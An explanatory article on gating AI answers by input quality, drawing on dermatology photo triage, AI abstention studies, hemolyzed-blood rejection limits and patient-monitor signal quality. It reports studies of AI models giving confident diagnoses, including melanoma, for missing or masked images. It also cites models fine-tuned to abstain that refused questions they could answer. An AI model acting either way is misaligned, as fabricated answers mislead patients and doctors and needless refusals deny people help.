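# Input-quality gating in AI systems

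## What an input-quality gate does

An input-quality gate checks whether the material an AI system receives can support an answer before that answer goes out. If the material cannot, the gate attaches a warning or holds the answer back. Otherwise, the answer goes out as usual.

Suppose a person photographs a mark on their forearm, sends the picture to an AI assistant and asks whether the mark is dangerous. If the picture is sharp and taken in daylight, the assistant can at least attempt an answer. But the picture may be blurred because the person's hand moved, or missing because the upload failed. It may show two marks when the person hasn't said which one worries them, or it may show their dog instead of their arm. The question is the same in every case, and unless something checks the picture, the reply may look much the same too.

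### Three kinds of bad input

The smeared picture is a degraded input, meaning one of the right kind that is damaged, noisy, incomplete or missing. The failed upload is the extreme case, since the sender meant to supply the right thing and none of it got through. *TrueImage* (2020), which describes a program for screening the photos that patients send to dermatologists, lists the usual problems: blur, light that discolors the skin, a mark that is cropped or too far away, lens distortion, a distracting background and an awkward orientation. Blur is the most common, then lighting, then framing. Background and orientation matter less, because a dermatologist can usually make an assessment in spite of them. Quality depends on the question being asked, so a gate should not reject a clear picture of a mole because of the patterned sofa behind it.

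The picture with two marks is an ambiguous input, meaning one that is intact but allows several readings or lacks a fact the answer depends on. A better camera would not help. The two marks are at least visible, whereas a missing fact may leave no trace. Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez (2024), in *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health*, give a case from emergency dispatch. A professor calls about a 20-year-old student in respiratory distress. The data entered include no known chronic respiratory disease, and an AI triage system rates the case as not life-threatening. A basic ambulance goes out, and the student dies on the way of a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Nothing in the entry was damaged or false, but the system had no record that she had recently started taking oral contraceptives, which raise the risk of clots. Sáez and his co-authors ask whether the system should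 have warned of high uncertainty or asked for more information.

The dog photograph is an out-of-scope input. It is intact and may be excellent, but nobody built or tested the system for that kind of image. An input can also fall out of scope because conditions have changed, even if the input itself looks the same. In a second version of the dispatch case, the call comes in March 2020 and the cause is a then-unknown effect of the new coronavirus. The entry on the screen could be identical, but a system trained on data from before the pandemic is now working in conditions its training data didn't cover.

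One photo can have all of these faults, but it helps to separate them because their remedies differ. The sender needs to retake a degraded photo, add a sentence to explain an ambiguous one, and consult a vet about the dog.

### Five responses

Once a check has found a fault, the system can do one of five things.

| Response | What the sender of the photo receives | What the sender still has to do |
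|---|---|---|
| Answer | An opinion on the mark | Decide whether to trust it, with no hint that the picture was poor |
| Flag | An opinion, with a warning about the picture | Judge how much the warning takes away from the opinion |
| Ask | A request for a new photo or a missing fact | Supply it, if possible |
| Defer | Word that a person will look at the case | Wait |
| Withhold | A statement that the system cannot answer from this picture | Find help elsewhere, or let the matter drop |

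When a photo is blurred, asking for another one seems like the obvious choice. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool* (2022) reports how this worked in a trial of the TrueImage program at two Stanford dermatology clinics. Patients photographed their own skin problem with a phone and submitted the picture once they were satisfied with it. When the program rejected a photo, it gave a reason and let the patient try again. After four failed attempts, it stopped asking and picked the best photo it had. Some limit like this seems unavoidable, since a person with a tremor, or with a mark between the shoulder blades, may never manage to take an acceptable picture. Asking for a fact is harder than asking for a photo, because somebody has to work out which fact is missing. In the dispatch case, a question about recent medication would have helped, but a general request to check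 the entry would probably have brought back the same entry.

A dermatologist who receives a deferred case sees no more in the blurred image than the model did. Deferring helps only because the dermatologist can phone the patient or bring them in.

A system can also combine these responses. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model given no image should both refuse to answer and ask for the missing data. Researchers who study language models call most of these responses abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer a query but allows for degrees, including half-abstention, in which a model says it cannot answer but offers a tentative guess. Here, abstaining means declining to commit to an answer, whatever happens next. The term covers only the model's behavior, and the system around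 the model determines whether the user then gets a request for a new photo, a referral or nothing.

### Other reasons for not answering

A system may fail to answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the input. Hospital laboratories have the same difficulty sorting out why they rejected a sample. In *Partitioning All-Cause Pre-Analytical Laboratory Rejections*, Arain, Alhawil and colleagues (2026) examined 35,476 rejected test orders at a Saudi hospital and asked, for each recorded reason, whether the laboratory would still have rejected a perfectly collected and handled specimen. It would have done so for 15,495 of the orders (44%), because the cause was administrative or logistical.

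The same test applies to the photo. If a perfect picture with a complete question would still have gone unanswered, the problem is not input quality, and retaking the photo won't fix it. The cause is usually one of three things. The model may have low confidence in its output because the mark could be any of several things. It may lack knowledge because the rash is so rare that its training data barely covered it. Or the request may be harmful, as when the sender asks how to cut the mark out with a kitchen knife.

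For an input *x* and a candidate answer *y*, Wen and colleagues define three separate scores, each from 0 to 1. The function *a*(*x*) scores how answerable the input is, *c*(*x*, *y*) scores the model's confidence in that answer to that input, and *h* scores how well the input, or the input and answer together, accord with human values. If any score is 0, the system abstains completely, and if all are 1, it answers. In between, the designer chooses a rule for combining them. A gate can use *a* before the model generates anything, because *a* depends only on *x*. Confidence requires a candidate answer, so a system that relies only on *c* has to infer the quality of the input from the model's confidence in its answer.

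Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) give an example of each reason in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding the year 2006 fixes it. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" is clear, but the novel does not exist, so the model has no knowledge to draw on. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock is also clear, but somebody might misuse the answer. Better wording would fix only the film question. For each reason, Itai and colleagues also compared a small open model's internal activity on such questions with its activity on matching answerable questions. The three resulting patterns overlapped only weakly, with similarities between 0.09 and 0.19 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

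The distinction between an out-of-scope input and missing knowledge is the least clear of these. A workable rule is that the people who build and test a system set its scope in advance, so a check can compare an input with it, while gaps in knowledge turn up one by one within that scope. For a system tested on human skin, the dog is out of scope, but the rare human rash is in scope even though the model does badly on it.

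Most models can report some form of confidence, but it does not reliably drop when the input is bad. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) masked the lesion in each of 200 skin photos and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that reads images and text, for a diagnosis. The model still gave one for 88% of the photos, typically basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt required the model to describe the visible lesion before deciding, it abstained on 72% of the masked photos instead of 12%.

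A model can also be uncertain about a well-formed question. Itai and colleagues asked their small model, Qwen3-4B, who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The question is short, grammatical and complete, but the character is made up. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not recall her, and it stayed uncertain. A check for damaged or ambiguous input would have correctly passed this question.

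Even experts are often unsure what a good photograph shows. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) examined 78 cases whose photos three dermatologists had all marked as gradable, meaning good enough to diagnose from. One dermatologist's first choice matched the leading diagnosis of the other two only 28.6% of the time, though these cases were harder than average, so the figure should not be generalized to dermatology as a whole. Dolphin and Knowles also measured how confident three inexpensive AI models were in their first diagnosis across a larger set of 318 gradable cases. The models' confidence averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and barely changed with difficulty, with a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.18 with the dermatologists' own confidence. Across all the diagnoses a model listed, higher ratings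 did go with more agreement. But because confidence in the first diagnosis hardly varied with the difficulty of the case, it is a poor candidate for detecting bad photos.

Medical testing has separate names for two kinds of non-result, meaning a report without a positive answer, a negative answer or a usable value. The result is invalid if the test failed or the input was unusable, as with the smear. It is inconclusive if the test worked but the reading fell between positive and negative, as with a sharp photo of a mark that may or may not be harmless. An invalid result calls for a new photo, but after an inconclusive one, a second photo of the same quality may add no information.

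### Why medicine is the comparison

Laboratories and bedside monitors must repeatedly decide whether to report a measurement. Under the US federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition, a laboratory's procedure manual must contain criteria for accepting and rejecting specimens. Another eCFR rule requires the laboratory to record the condition of specimens that fail those criteria and what became of them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the same information on the test report, where the doctor would see it.

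The faults correspond fairly well to those of the photo. Arain and colleagues counted 905,018 test orders over 25 months, of which the laboratory rejected 2.21% because of the specimen itself. Clotted samples made up 26.2% of these rejections and hemolysis, the breaking of red blood cells, 23.0%. Both are degraded inputs, as are the samples that never arrived (7.8%), which correspond to the failed upload. Another 20.2% were the wrong sample type, which is close to out of scope. Ambiguity appears mostly as a labeling problem. *Can Time Determine Preanalytical Quality?* lists faulty patient identification, wrong barcodes and blood drawn from the wrong patient among the official reasons for rejection. A gate that checks only the quality of the sample can miss the last of these faults, because the blood itself may be flawless.

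A patient monitor has to deal with input quality continuously. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a fingertip, and movement or nail polish can spoil the signal. Philips (2025) describes patient monitors that permanently flag signal quality with an indicator displayed alongside the oxygen measurement. ManualsLib's *Visual Indicators*, a page from one oximeter's manual, lists signs of trouble that include a blinking red light, a dash on the oxygen display and frozen digits. The dash withholds the reading, but frozen digits are more ambiguous because an old reading looks much like a steady one. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the international standard for these devices, distinguishes alarm conditions that arise in the patient from those that arise in the equipment. It also defines a "declared range", within which the manufacturer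 specifies the accuracy, and notes that the displayed range can extend beyond it.

The comparison with a laboratory test is limited because the test answers one fixed question about one kind of sample, so its criteria can be narrow. An AI assistant accepts nearly any picture with nearly any question, and somebody has to decide what picture quality is good enough for each combination.

### The case for gating and the case against

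The main argument for a gate is that a wrong answer from a bad input looks like any other answer, so the fault is visible only at the input, where the gate acts. Asadi and colleagues asked a leading model to diagnose skin pictures that they never supplied. It responded with mirages, which are confident answers about an image that was not there, and its diagnoses included melanoma. If a person got such a reply after a failed upload, nothing in it would alert them to the problem, or alert a doctor or second program that received it later.

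But a gate also denies some people help. Coverage is the share of all inputs for which a system gives an answer, and strict gates can cut it severely. Of the 716 cases that three dermatologists reviewed in the collection Dolphin and Knowles used, all three called the images gradable in only 318. A gate that required all three to agree would have a coverage of 44% and turn away more than half of the people who had photographed their skin. Many of them would have sent a picture that at least one specialist was willing to work from.

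Delay is a drawback even when a second attempt succeeds. *Reducing hemolysis in emergency departments* reports that rejecting a hemolyzed sample disrupts the patient, delays diagnosis or treatment, and costs money. A gate also stops some answers that would have been correct, an error known as false rejection. Training a model to abstain can produce the same error without a gate. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which models fine-tuned to abstain refused more questions that they should have answered. False rejections are hard to count because nobody ordinarily checks an answer that was withheld, whereas a wrong answer that went out may come to light when the patient gets worse. To count them, somebody has to record the withheld answers and compare them with what the patients turned out to have.

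## Setting limits on a spoiled sample: how laboratories handle hemolyzed blood

A gate needs a limit, a degree of damage beyond which it withholds the answer. Laboratories can find this limit for hemolyzed blood by deliberately spoiling a good sample and measuring how far the results drift. The limit is different for each test. Specialists still disagree about what a laboratory should do with a sample that exceeds it.

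### How broken cells change a result

Potassium is the standard example. Too much of it in the blood can upset the heart's rhythm, so a high reading gets attention quickly. Analyzers usually measure it in plasma, the liquid part of blood, or in serum, the liquid left after blood clots. *A Reference chart for clinical biochemical tests of hemolyzed serum samples* gives a normal serum level of 3.5 to 5.5 millimoles per liter (mmol/L), against about 150 inside the red cells. By its calculation, if 1% of the cells burst, the reading rises by 1.5 mmol/L, enough to turn a normal 4.2 into a worrying 5.7. Most often the cells burst during or after the blood draw, because of the needle, the suction of the tube or rough transport to the laboratory, so the potassium in the patient's body has not changed.

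Other substances leak out in the same way. Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that doctors use as a general sign of tissue damage, rises even more steeply than potassium, and so does aspartate aminotransferase (AST), which they use mainly to look for liver damage. But creatinine, a measure of kidney function, can come out too low, and so can bilirubin on some analyzers. A doctor who knows only that a sample was hemolyzed therefore doesn't know which way to adjust the results.

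The analyzer can't distinguish leaked potassium from the patient's own. It can detect hemoglobin, the red pigment that belongs inside the cells, and from this it computes the hemolysis index, an estimate of how much hemoglobin has escaped. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Determination of hemolysis index thresholds for biochemical tests on Siemens Advia 2400*, give the formula for one machine. It measures how much light the plasma absorbs at 571 and 596 nanometers to pick up hemoglobin, and at 658 and 694 nanometers to pick up cloudiness from fat. The index is then

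HI = 3942.6 × (*A*H − 1.156 × *A*L)

where *A*H is the hemoglobin absorbance and *A*L the fat absorbance. The subtraction keeps a fatty sample from passing for a hemolyzed one.

A sample's hemolysis index depends on the analyzer. The Roche analyzers in *Time as a significant factor in the release of potassium* use 570 and 600 nanometers, and with the usual scaling their index roughly equals free hemoglobin in milligrams per deciliter. A sample with 1 gram per liter (g/L) of free hemoglobin would score about 100 on those analyzers and, by Du and colleagues' conversion, about 52 on the Siemens machine. Some analyzers print only a row of plus signs. A limit copied from one laboratory to another can easily be wrong for this reason alone, so it is safer to state limits in g/L of free hemoglobin.

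Even a good blood sample contains a little free hemoglobin. *Is There a Risk of Misinterpretation of Potassium Concentration from Undetectable Hemolysis* gives normal levels of 0.10 to 0.13 g/L in plasma and about twice that in serum, and cites 0.5 g/L as the agreed point at which a sample counts as hemolyzed. Visual inspection is a poor substitute for the hemolysis index. According to Cadamuro, Lippi and colleagues (2019), in *European survey on preanalytical sample handling*, people can hardly see hemolysis below 0.3 g/L, but LDH and AST results are already significantly off at that level.

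### From hemoglobin to a limit

Uçar, Çat and colleagues (2022), in *Interferograms plotted with reference change value (RCV) may facilitate the management*, carried out the whole procedure at a hospital in Istanbul. They drew two tubes of blood from each of ten healthy volunteers. They spun one tube immediately to get clean plasma, and forced the blood from the other through a needle ten times before spinning it, which left more than 10 g/L of free hemoglobin in the plasma. Then they mixed each volunteer's two plasmas to make samples with 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 g/L of free hemoglobin. Because both plasmas came from the same person, any difference between the mixtures and the clean plasma had to come from the broken cells.

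They measured five substances in every mixture and plotted the percentage change against free hemoglobin, a graph known as an interferogram. For potassium the points fell close to a straight line:

bias (%) = 0.30 + 7.51 × free hemoglobin (g/L)

The line shows the average error to expect in a result, but not how much error is acceptable. Reagent manufacturers often set that limit at 10% for every test, a figure that *Cross-interference of hemolysis, icterus and lipemia* describes as arbitrary. A uniform limit ignores how much each substance varies naturally. In a healthy person, potassium stays within a narrow range from day to day, while the liver enzyme alanine aminotransferase (ALT) varies more than twice as much, so a 10% error matters more for potassium.

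Laboratories can instead derive two cut-offs from the natural variation. The lower one marks analytically significant bias, the point at which the measurement no longer meets its quality specification. Uçar and colleagues set it at half the within-subject biological variation (CVi), which is the standard deviation of a person's level around its usual value, as a percentage of that value. For potassium, CVi is 4.1%, so the lower cut-off is about 2%, and the line reaches 2% at 0.2 g/L.

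The upper cut-off marks clinically significant bias, and for this they used the reference change value (RCV):

RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa is the analytical variation, which is the scatter in the laboratory's repeated measurements of the same material, also as a percentage. The inner root combines the two sources of scatter. The √2 accounts for variation in both of the results being compared, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. Two results from a stable patient will differ by more than the RCV only about one time in twenty.

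Uçar and colleagues ran control samples on 20 days and got a CVa of 1.5% for potassium. So

RCV = 1.96 × 1.414 × √(1.5² + 4.1²) = 2.77 × 4.37 = 12.1%

and the hemoglobin at which the line reaches that bias is

(12.1 − 0.30) / 7.51 = 1.6 g/L.

This is far better than a guess, but "clinically" is too strong a word. A change that exceeds the RCV is larger than ordinary variation, but it would not necessarily alter treatment. A 12% bias would raise a potassium of 4.0 to 4.5, and no one would act on it. The same bias would raise 4.8 to 5.4, above the upper limit of 5.1 that many hospitals use.

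The line is also an average. At 1 g/L the mean bias was 8.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points between people. If those differences follow a bell curve, as they appeared to, roughly one sample in five at 1 g/L has a bias above the RCV, and about half do at the limit of 1.6 g/L. These shares are rough because they come from only ten volunteers, but a sample just under the limit can easily have a bias well above the RCV.

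### One tube, several limits

Uçar and colleagues' upper cut-offs ranged from 0.5 g/L for LDH to 5.9 g/L for ALT. If a tube measures 0.6 g/L, the right decision by their figures depends on the test. The laboratory can release the ALT result without a warning, should attach a warning to the potassium and AST results, and should withhold the LDH result.

Published limits for the same test also differ. The table compares the Istanbul figures with the limits used at La Paz University Hospital in Madrid, reported in *Reducing hemolysis in emergency departments*, and the limits Du and colleagues calculated in Tianjin.

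| Test | Warn above, Uçar and colleagues | Withhold above, Uçar and colleagues | Withhold above, Madrid | Limit, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDH | 0.3 g/L | 0.5 g/L | 1.0 g/L | None calculable |
| AST | 0.2 g/L | 0.8 g/L | 2.0 g/L | 0.65 g/L |
| Potassium | 0.2 g/L | 1.6 g/L | 2.0 g/L | 0.60 g/L |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of criterion. Du and colleagues used the total allowable error rather than the RCV. US regulations set this tolerance for judging laboratories, and for potassium it is 0.5 mmol/L. Curve fitting also contributes to the spread. Their potassium limit is an index of 4.07, but their undamaged samples averaged 7.3, so a laboratory that applied the limit literally would reject much of its good blood.

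The LDH fits in both studies have the same weakness. Du and colleagues' curve implies a bias of 24% in a sample with an index of zero, already above the 20% they allowed, which is why the calculation produced no usable limit. Uçar and colleagues' line implies a bias of minus 22% in a sample with no free hemoglobin. An undamaged sample has no bias by definition, so both results are impossible. LDH results go wrong at hemoglobin levels below the lowest mixture anyone measured, where a line fitted to heavily spoiled samples is a poor guide. Drawing a straight line from zero to the Istanbul result at 1 g/L, where LDH was up by 51%, lowers the limit from 0.5 to about 0.4 g/L.

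The kind of patient, or the method of breaking the cells, may matter too. Dobrijević and Pastor (2026), in *When Hemolysis Misleads*, divided blood from 26 children into portions and pushed some of them through a needle two, four or eight times. In the mildest category, from 0.5 to 0.99 g/L, potassium rose by an average of 22%, AST by 38% and LDH by 90%. The Istanbul line predicts a rise of no more than 8% for potassium in that range. A laboratory that used the Istanbul limit for these samples would release potassium values with a bias nearly twice the RCV. Both experiments used analyzers from the same manufacturer, so the machine is not the obvious explanation, but they differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to age with confidence. A laboratory should therefore check a limit on its own patients and equipment before relying on it.

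### The European recommendation

A working group of the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine turned the two cut-offs into a procedure. *Practical recommendations for managing hemolyzed samples in clinical chemistry testing* (Lippi, Cadamuro and colleagues, 2018) describes four steps for adults and older children. The steps are shown below with the Istanbul limits for potassium.

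| Free hemoglobin | What the laboratory releases | What the comment tells the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 g/L | The potassium result | No comment |
| 0.2 to 1.6 g/L | The potassium result | Hemolysis may have raised the value; consider a new sample |
| 1.6 to 10 g/L | No potassium result, though other tests may still pass | Hemolysis exceeds what the test can tolerate; consider a new sample |
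| Above 10 g/L | No chemistry results | The sample is hemolyzed; consider a new sample |

In the second step, the comment must state the direction of the bias, and the laboratory must include it even when the value is in the normal range. Lippi and colleagues justify releasing these values by arguing that the bias is too small to lead to wrong treatment, while withholding a very high or very low potassium result could delay treatment of a dangerous condition. They also expect doctors to miss some comments. Where that is common, they suggest printing "see comment" in place of the number and putting the number in the comment, so that nobody reads the number without the comment.

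The last step, withholding every result at 10 g/L of free hemoglobin, is based more on a lack of data than on measurement. Most interference studies stop at that level, so nobody knows how the various tests behave beyond it, and blood with that much damage has probably deteriorated in other ways. However, red cells sometimes break inside the body, through disease or a bad transfusion. The free hemoglobin is then a finding about the patient, and withholding everything could hide an emergency. Szoke, Caruso and colleagues looked for such patients in *Suppressing all test results in grossly hemolyzed samples* (2018). Over a year, their Milan laboratory received 166,752 samples, of which 60 reached 10 g/L. They reviewed the records and talked to the doctors in charge, but could not diagnose hemolysis inside the body in any of the 60. This supports the rule, although zero out of 60 is still compatible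 with a true rate of about 5%, and the laboratory cannot recognize an exception without a phone call.

Lippi and colleagues concede a weakness in the cut-offs. The CVi figures come from healthy people, whose levels vary far less than those of critically ill patients. The resulting RCV may therefore be too strict in intensive care, and the laboratory may withhold results from patients who need them most.

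### Why not correct the number?

Lippi and colleagues strongly advise laboratories against estimating the leaked potassium from the amount of leaked hemoglobin, subtracting it, and reporting the rest. The amount of potassium that accompanies a gram of hemoglobin differs widely between people, partly because their red cells differ in size, and it also depends on how the cells broke.

A formula based on the Istanbul data would take off 8% at 1 g/L, the average bias. But with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the true bias in a given person could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 17%, so the uncertainty would be about as large as the correction. At 10 g/L the uncertainty would be smaller in proportion, but the leftover error for a person with a normal level would be around half a mmol/L in either direction, a third of the width of the normal range. The corrected value would keep much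 of the error but look like any other potassium result, so the doctor would lose the sign of a fault that a warning provides.

In the survey by Cadamuro and colleagues, 89% of the laboratories that checked for hemolysis never corrected a result for it, 8% did so if a doctor asked, and 3% always did.

### Report it or suppress it

In 2017 two groups of European laboratory specialists argued in print over what to do with a result that hemolysis has altered. One group wanted to report it, along with full information on how hemolyzed the sample was and how that affects the test. They reasoned that the laboratory usually knows nothing about the patient, while the doctor does and may only need to know whether the value is raised or lowered. The other group wanted to suppress the result, tell the doctor promptly and ask for a new sample. They doubted that anyone could set a valid standard of accuracy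 for hemolyzed blood, pointed out that most tests are quick to repeat, and expected comments on the results to go unread in crowded emergency departments. Leading members of both groups then signed the 2018 recommendation, under which laboratories report the result with information about the hemolysis if the alteration is below the reference change value (RCV), and suppress it and request a new sample if the alteration is above it.

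*Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* (Wilson, Adelman and colleagues, 2020) provides a test of the cases where the two sides still differ. The researchers compared hemolyzed potassium results above 5.1 from two US emergency departments with repeats from clean samples. In 66 patients, the median fell from 5.8 to 3.9 on the repeat, and no repeat showed high potassium. That drop is a bias of almost 50%, four times the RCV, so the European procedure would probably have suppressed most of the original results.

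All 66 alarms were false, and the first reading had essentially no correlation with the true level (*r*² = 0.005), so a 6.2 was no more worrying than a 5.4. These findings give some support to suppression, but they come from a selected group. Wilson and colleagues began with 399 cases and kept only patients under 65 with healthy kidneys, no blood cancer, no drugs that affect potassium and a repeat test within 12 hours. They chose these criteria because such people rarely have high potassium. The results can't be extended to a patient with failing kidneys, for whom a reading of 5.8 might be partly real. Even within the group, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of true high potassium extends up to 6%.

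Age, kidney function and medication made it possible to recognize the false alarms, and doctors have that information while laboratories usually don't. Wilson and colleagues concluded that such patients may not need a second blood draw, which would spare them a median wait of 145 minutes between samples. A doctor can reach that conclusion after seeing the hemolyzed value because leaked potassium can only raise the reading. If the report shows 5.8, the true level is very unlikely to be higher. If the laboratory withholds the value, the doctor doesn't have that upper limit.

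Figures from the Madrid hospital suggest that suppression removes mostly false alarms. Its laboratory withholds results from doctors when the index is over the limit but keeps them on file, so the withheld results can be counted. Over four ordinary weeks in 2025, 404 of 6,660 potassium results were above the normal range, and the laboratory withheld 205 of them, about half. The high results that doctors saw made up 3.0% of all potassium tests. In another week, the emergency department switched to tubes with weaker suction, hemolysis fell sharply, and 2.7% of all potassium results were high. If the patients were similar, the limit brought the share of high results that doctors saw close to what cleaner blood would have given. These totals can't show whether the 205 included a few patients whose potassium really was high.

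Hemolysis can also make a low potassium look normal. If a patient's true level is 3.2 mmol/L, below the usual lower limit of 3.5, a sample at the Istanbul limit of 1.6 g/L gains about half a mmol/L from the broken cells, and the report shows a normal-looking 3.7. *The importance of hemolysis detection among neonates for interpretation of potassium results* describes a newborn whose third sample was hemolyzed, which suggested that the true potassium was low. A clean sample 12 hours later confirmed it. Repeating the test is not always practical. In another newborn, the staff did not repeat a series of hemolyzed samples because they were concerned about taking too much blood, and a new sample might have been hemolyzed as well.

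It is hard to say how often a low potassium goes unnoticed in this way. At the Madrid hospital, the share of results below 3.5 stayed at about 7% in all five weeks, although hemolysis was far less common in the week with the new tubes. If masking were common, more low results should have appeared that week. Masking is therefore probably infrequent there, but it can still seriously harm a patient.

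The direction of the bias seems to matter more than either side's general rule allows. A low potassium reading in a hemolyzed sample reliably indicates low potassium, because the true value can only be lower still, and suppressing it withholds a finding that calls for treatment. A normal reading makes high potassium unlikely but leaves low potassium possible. A high reading in a low-risk patient is of little use to the doctor. The European procedure treats all three alike once the sample is over the limit, because it is based on the hemoglobin and not the potassium reading. A procedure that took the reading into account could release low values with a comment and still hold back high ones, but the laboratory would still need clinical context. In a case cited in IVTeam's *can the rejection of hemolyzed samples jeopardize patient safety*, doctors had given a 10-year-old with an asthma attack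 a drug that can lower potassium and needed to know the level soon afterward, which the laboratory could not have learned from the sample.

### How often it happens, and how differently laboratories respond

Estimates of how common hemolysis is depend on the measure and the setting. *Evaluation of 18 quality indicators from the external quality assurance preanalytical programme* reports that laboratories in a Spanish quality program removed at least one result because of hemolysis from a median of 0.5% of serum samples. Hemolysis is much more common in samples from emergency departments. In a Madrid emergency department, 16% to 19% of samples exceeded 1 g/L of free hemoglobin in ordinary weeks, compared with under 6% in the week it used new tubes.

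The choice of test also strongly affected coverage at that hospital. In the ordinary weeks, the laboratory withheld 14% to 19% of LDH results, but only about 5% to 7% of potassium results and under 2% of creatinine results from the same set of samples. With the new tubes, the total number of withheld results fell from around 250 a week to 43, without any change to the limits. A trial of one week in one department can't prove that the gain would last, but the better tubes let the laboratory release more results without accepting lower-quality samples, which no adjustment to the limits could have done.

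Laboratories vary widely in how they classify and reject hemolyzed blood. *Practices for Identifying and Rejecting Hemolyzed Specimens Are Highly Variable* (Howanitz, Lehman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 846 laboratories, which used 69 different terms for degrees of hemolysis and 16 different cut-offs for rejection. The most common cut-off was "moderate". About 7% of the laboratories rejected every hemolyzed specimen and 4% rejected none.

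The European survey drew 1,405 responses from 37 countries. Of the laboratories that checked for hemolysis, 77% rejected only the affected tests, 14% released all results with a general comment, 7.4% rejected the whole sample, and 1.2% released all results without comment. The same sample could therefore get a full report from one laboratory and no results from another, and Cadamuro and colleagues consider both extremes harmful.

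The limits behind these decisions were often untested. Just over half of the laboratories that checked for hemolysis took their cut-offs from the manufacturer, and of those, only 17% had verified all the cut-offs and another 22% had verified some. Only a quarter of the laboratories with an automatic index regularly ran control samples to check its accuracy, though at the time no one sold a control made for the purpose. Many laboratories therefore held the index to a lower standard than the instrument that measures potassium, even though they used the index to decide whether to report the potassium result.

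### Checking whole blood

Until recently, a large group of potassium results had no such gate. Emergency departments and intensive care units often use a blood gas analyzer near the bedside, which measures potassium in whole blood within minutes. Nobody spins the sample first, so the color of the intact red cells hides any hemoglobin that has leaked. Of the 86 laboratories in Howanitz and colleagues' survey that measured potassium and similar substances in whole blood, 57% did not check for hemolysis. Another 24% spun every sample and looked at the color, which loses much of the speed that makes the bedside test useful.

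Newer analyzers separate the plasma inside the machine. In *Improved potassium reliability in whole blood through hemolysis detection*, Pighi, Salvagno and colleagues (2025) tested one of these, the GEM Premier 7000. The analyzer uses sound waves to push the cells aside, measures the light that the plasma absorbs, and flags the potassium result if free hemoglobin exceeds 1.16 g/L. The result takes about 45 seconds. They took blood from 26 laboratory staff, divided each sample into six portions, left one intact, and passed the other five through a fine needle one to five times to damage the cells. They checked whether the analyzer flagged every portion in which potassium had risen by more than 7.4%, their limit for acceptable error.

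At the manufacturer's setting, the flag caught 89% of the affected portions and raised no false alarms. Lowering the limit to 1.02 g/L raised that to 94%, still without false alarms. The lower setting agrees well with the Istanbul line, which reaches 7.4% at about 0.95 g/L, though the two groups used different machines. The evidence is thin. Pighi and colleagues chose the lower limit using the same data they tested it on, and they dropped eight of the 26 volunteers because at least one portion of their blood was too hemolyzed for the analyzer to measure. All the blood came from healthy people, so the study did not test the flag on sick patients, the people these machines are meant for.

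Hospitals may also not use a detector even when they have one. Wu, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Hemolytic Blood Samples from High-Risk Clinical Areas*, note that US accrediting bodies recommend checks for hemolysis but do not require them, and that even some central laboratories do not measure the hemolysis index. They recommend how to report both normal and high potassium results from hemolyzed samples. Guidance on normal results matters at the bedside because a doctor may act on a reassuring result within minutes.

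## Measuring signal quality during patient monitoring

Patient-monitoring software has to judge its input repeatedly, unlike a laboratory, which judges a tube of blood once. The signal can go bad and recover several times a minute because the patient coughs, rolls over or tugs at a wire. Grading a whole hour at once would either discard the good stretches or let the bad ones through, so the software divides the signal into short segments and gives each one a signal quality index, a number that indicates how usable the segment is.

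Breathing, for example, is hard to measure. Hospital monitors usually pass a weak current between electrodes on the patient's chest. The chest's electrical impedance changes as it expands and contracts with each breath, but it also changes when the patient moves. *An impedance pneumography signal quality index* (Charlton, Bonnici and colleagues, 2021) describes an index that grades this signal in 32-second segments, each long enough for eight breaths at 15 breaths a minute. A longer segment tends to give a more accurate breathing rate, while a shorter one fits more easily between two bursts of movement and follows changes more closely.

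### Building an index

The simplest check is whether there is any signal at all. *MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG* (Moulaeifard, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) grades a large collection of intensive-care recordings, first checking for missing samples and flat lines. It counts a signal as flat if one value repeats for more than a second, or if four or more samples in a row equal the signal's minimum or maximum. The second rule can catch a wave whose top was cut off because it exceeded the recorder's range. Breathing is slower than the pulse, so a breathing signal counts as flat only after five seconds without change.

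Next come physiological limits. Blood pressure can change only so fast, and the peak pressure in a heartbeat cannot be lower than the minimum. Charlton and colleagues apply limits of this kind to the timing of breaths. Their software finds the peaks and troughs in the trace, counts the time from one peak to the next as a breath, and then sets three conditions:

- The standard deviation of the breath durations must be less than a quarter of their mean.
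- Fewer than 15% of the breaths may last more than 1.5 times, or less than half, the median duration.
- Valid breaths must fill more than 60% of the segment.

For eight breaths of about four seconds each, the durations can therefore scatter by up to a second. One breath can fall outside the range in the second condition if the overall scatter stays within its limit, but the segment fails if two do.

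Plausible timing doesn't prove that the peaks are breaths, since a patient who fidgets steadily could produce much the same pattern. The last step, template matching, therefore compares their shapes. The software cuts out a stretch of signal around each peak, as long as the average breath, and scales the pieces to the same size. It averages them into a template *T* and correlates each breath *b* with that template:

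*T* = (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ) / *n*

*R* = (corr(*b*₁, *T*) + corr(*b*₂, *T*) + … + corr(*b*ₙ, *T*)) / *n*

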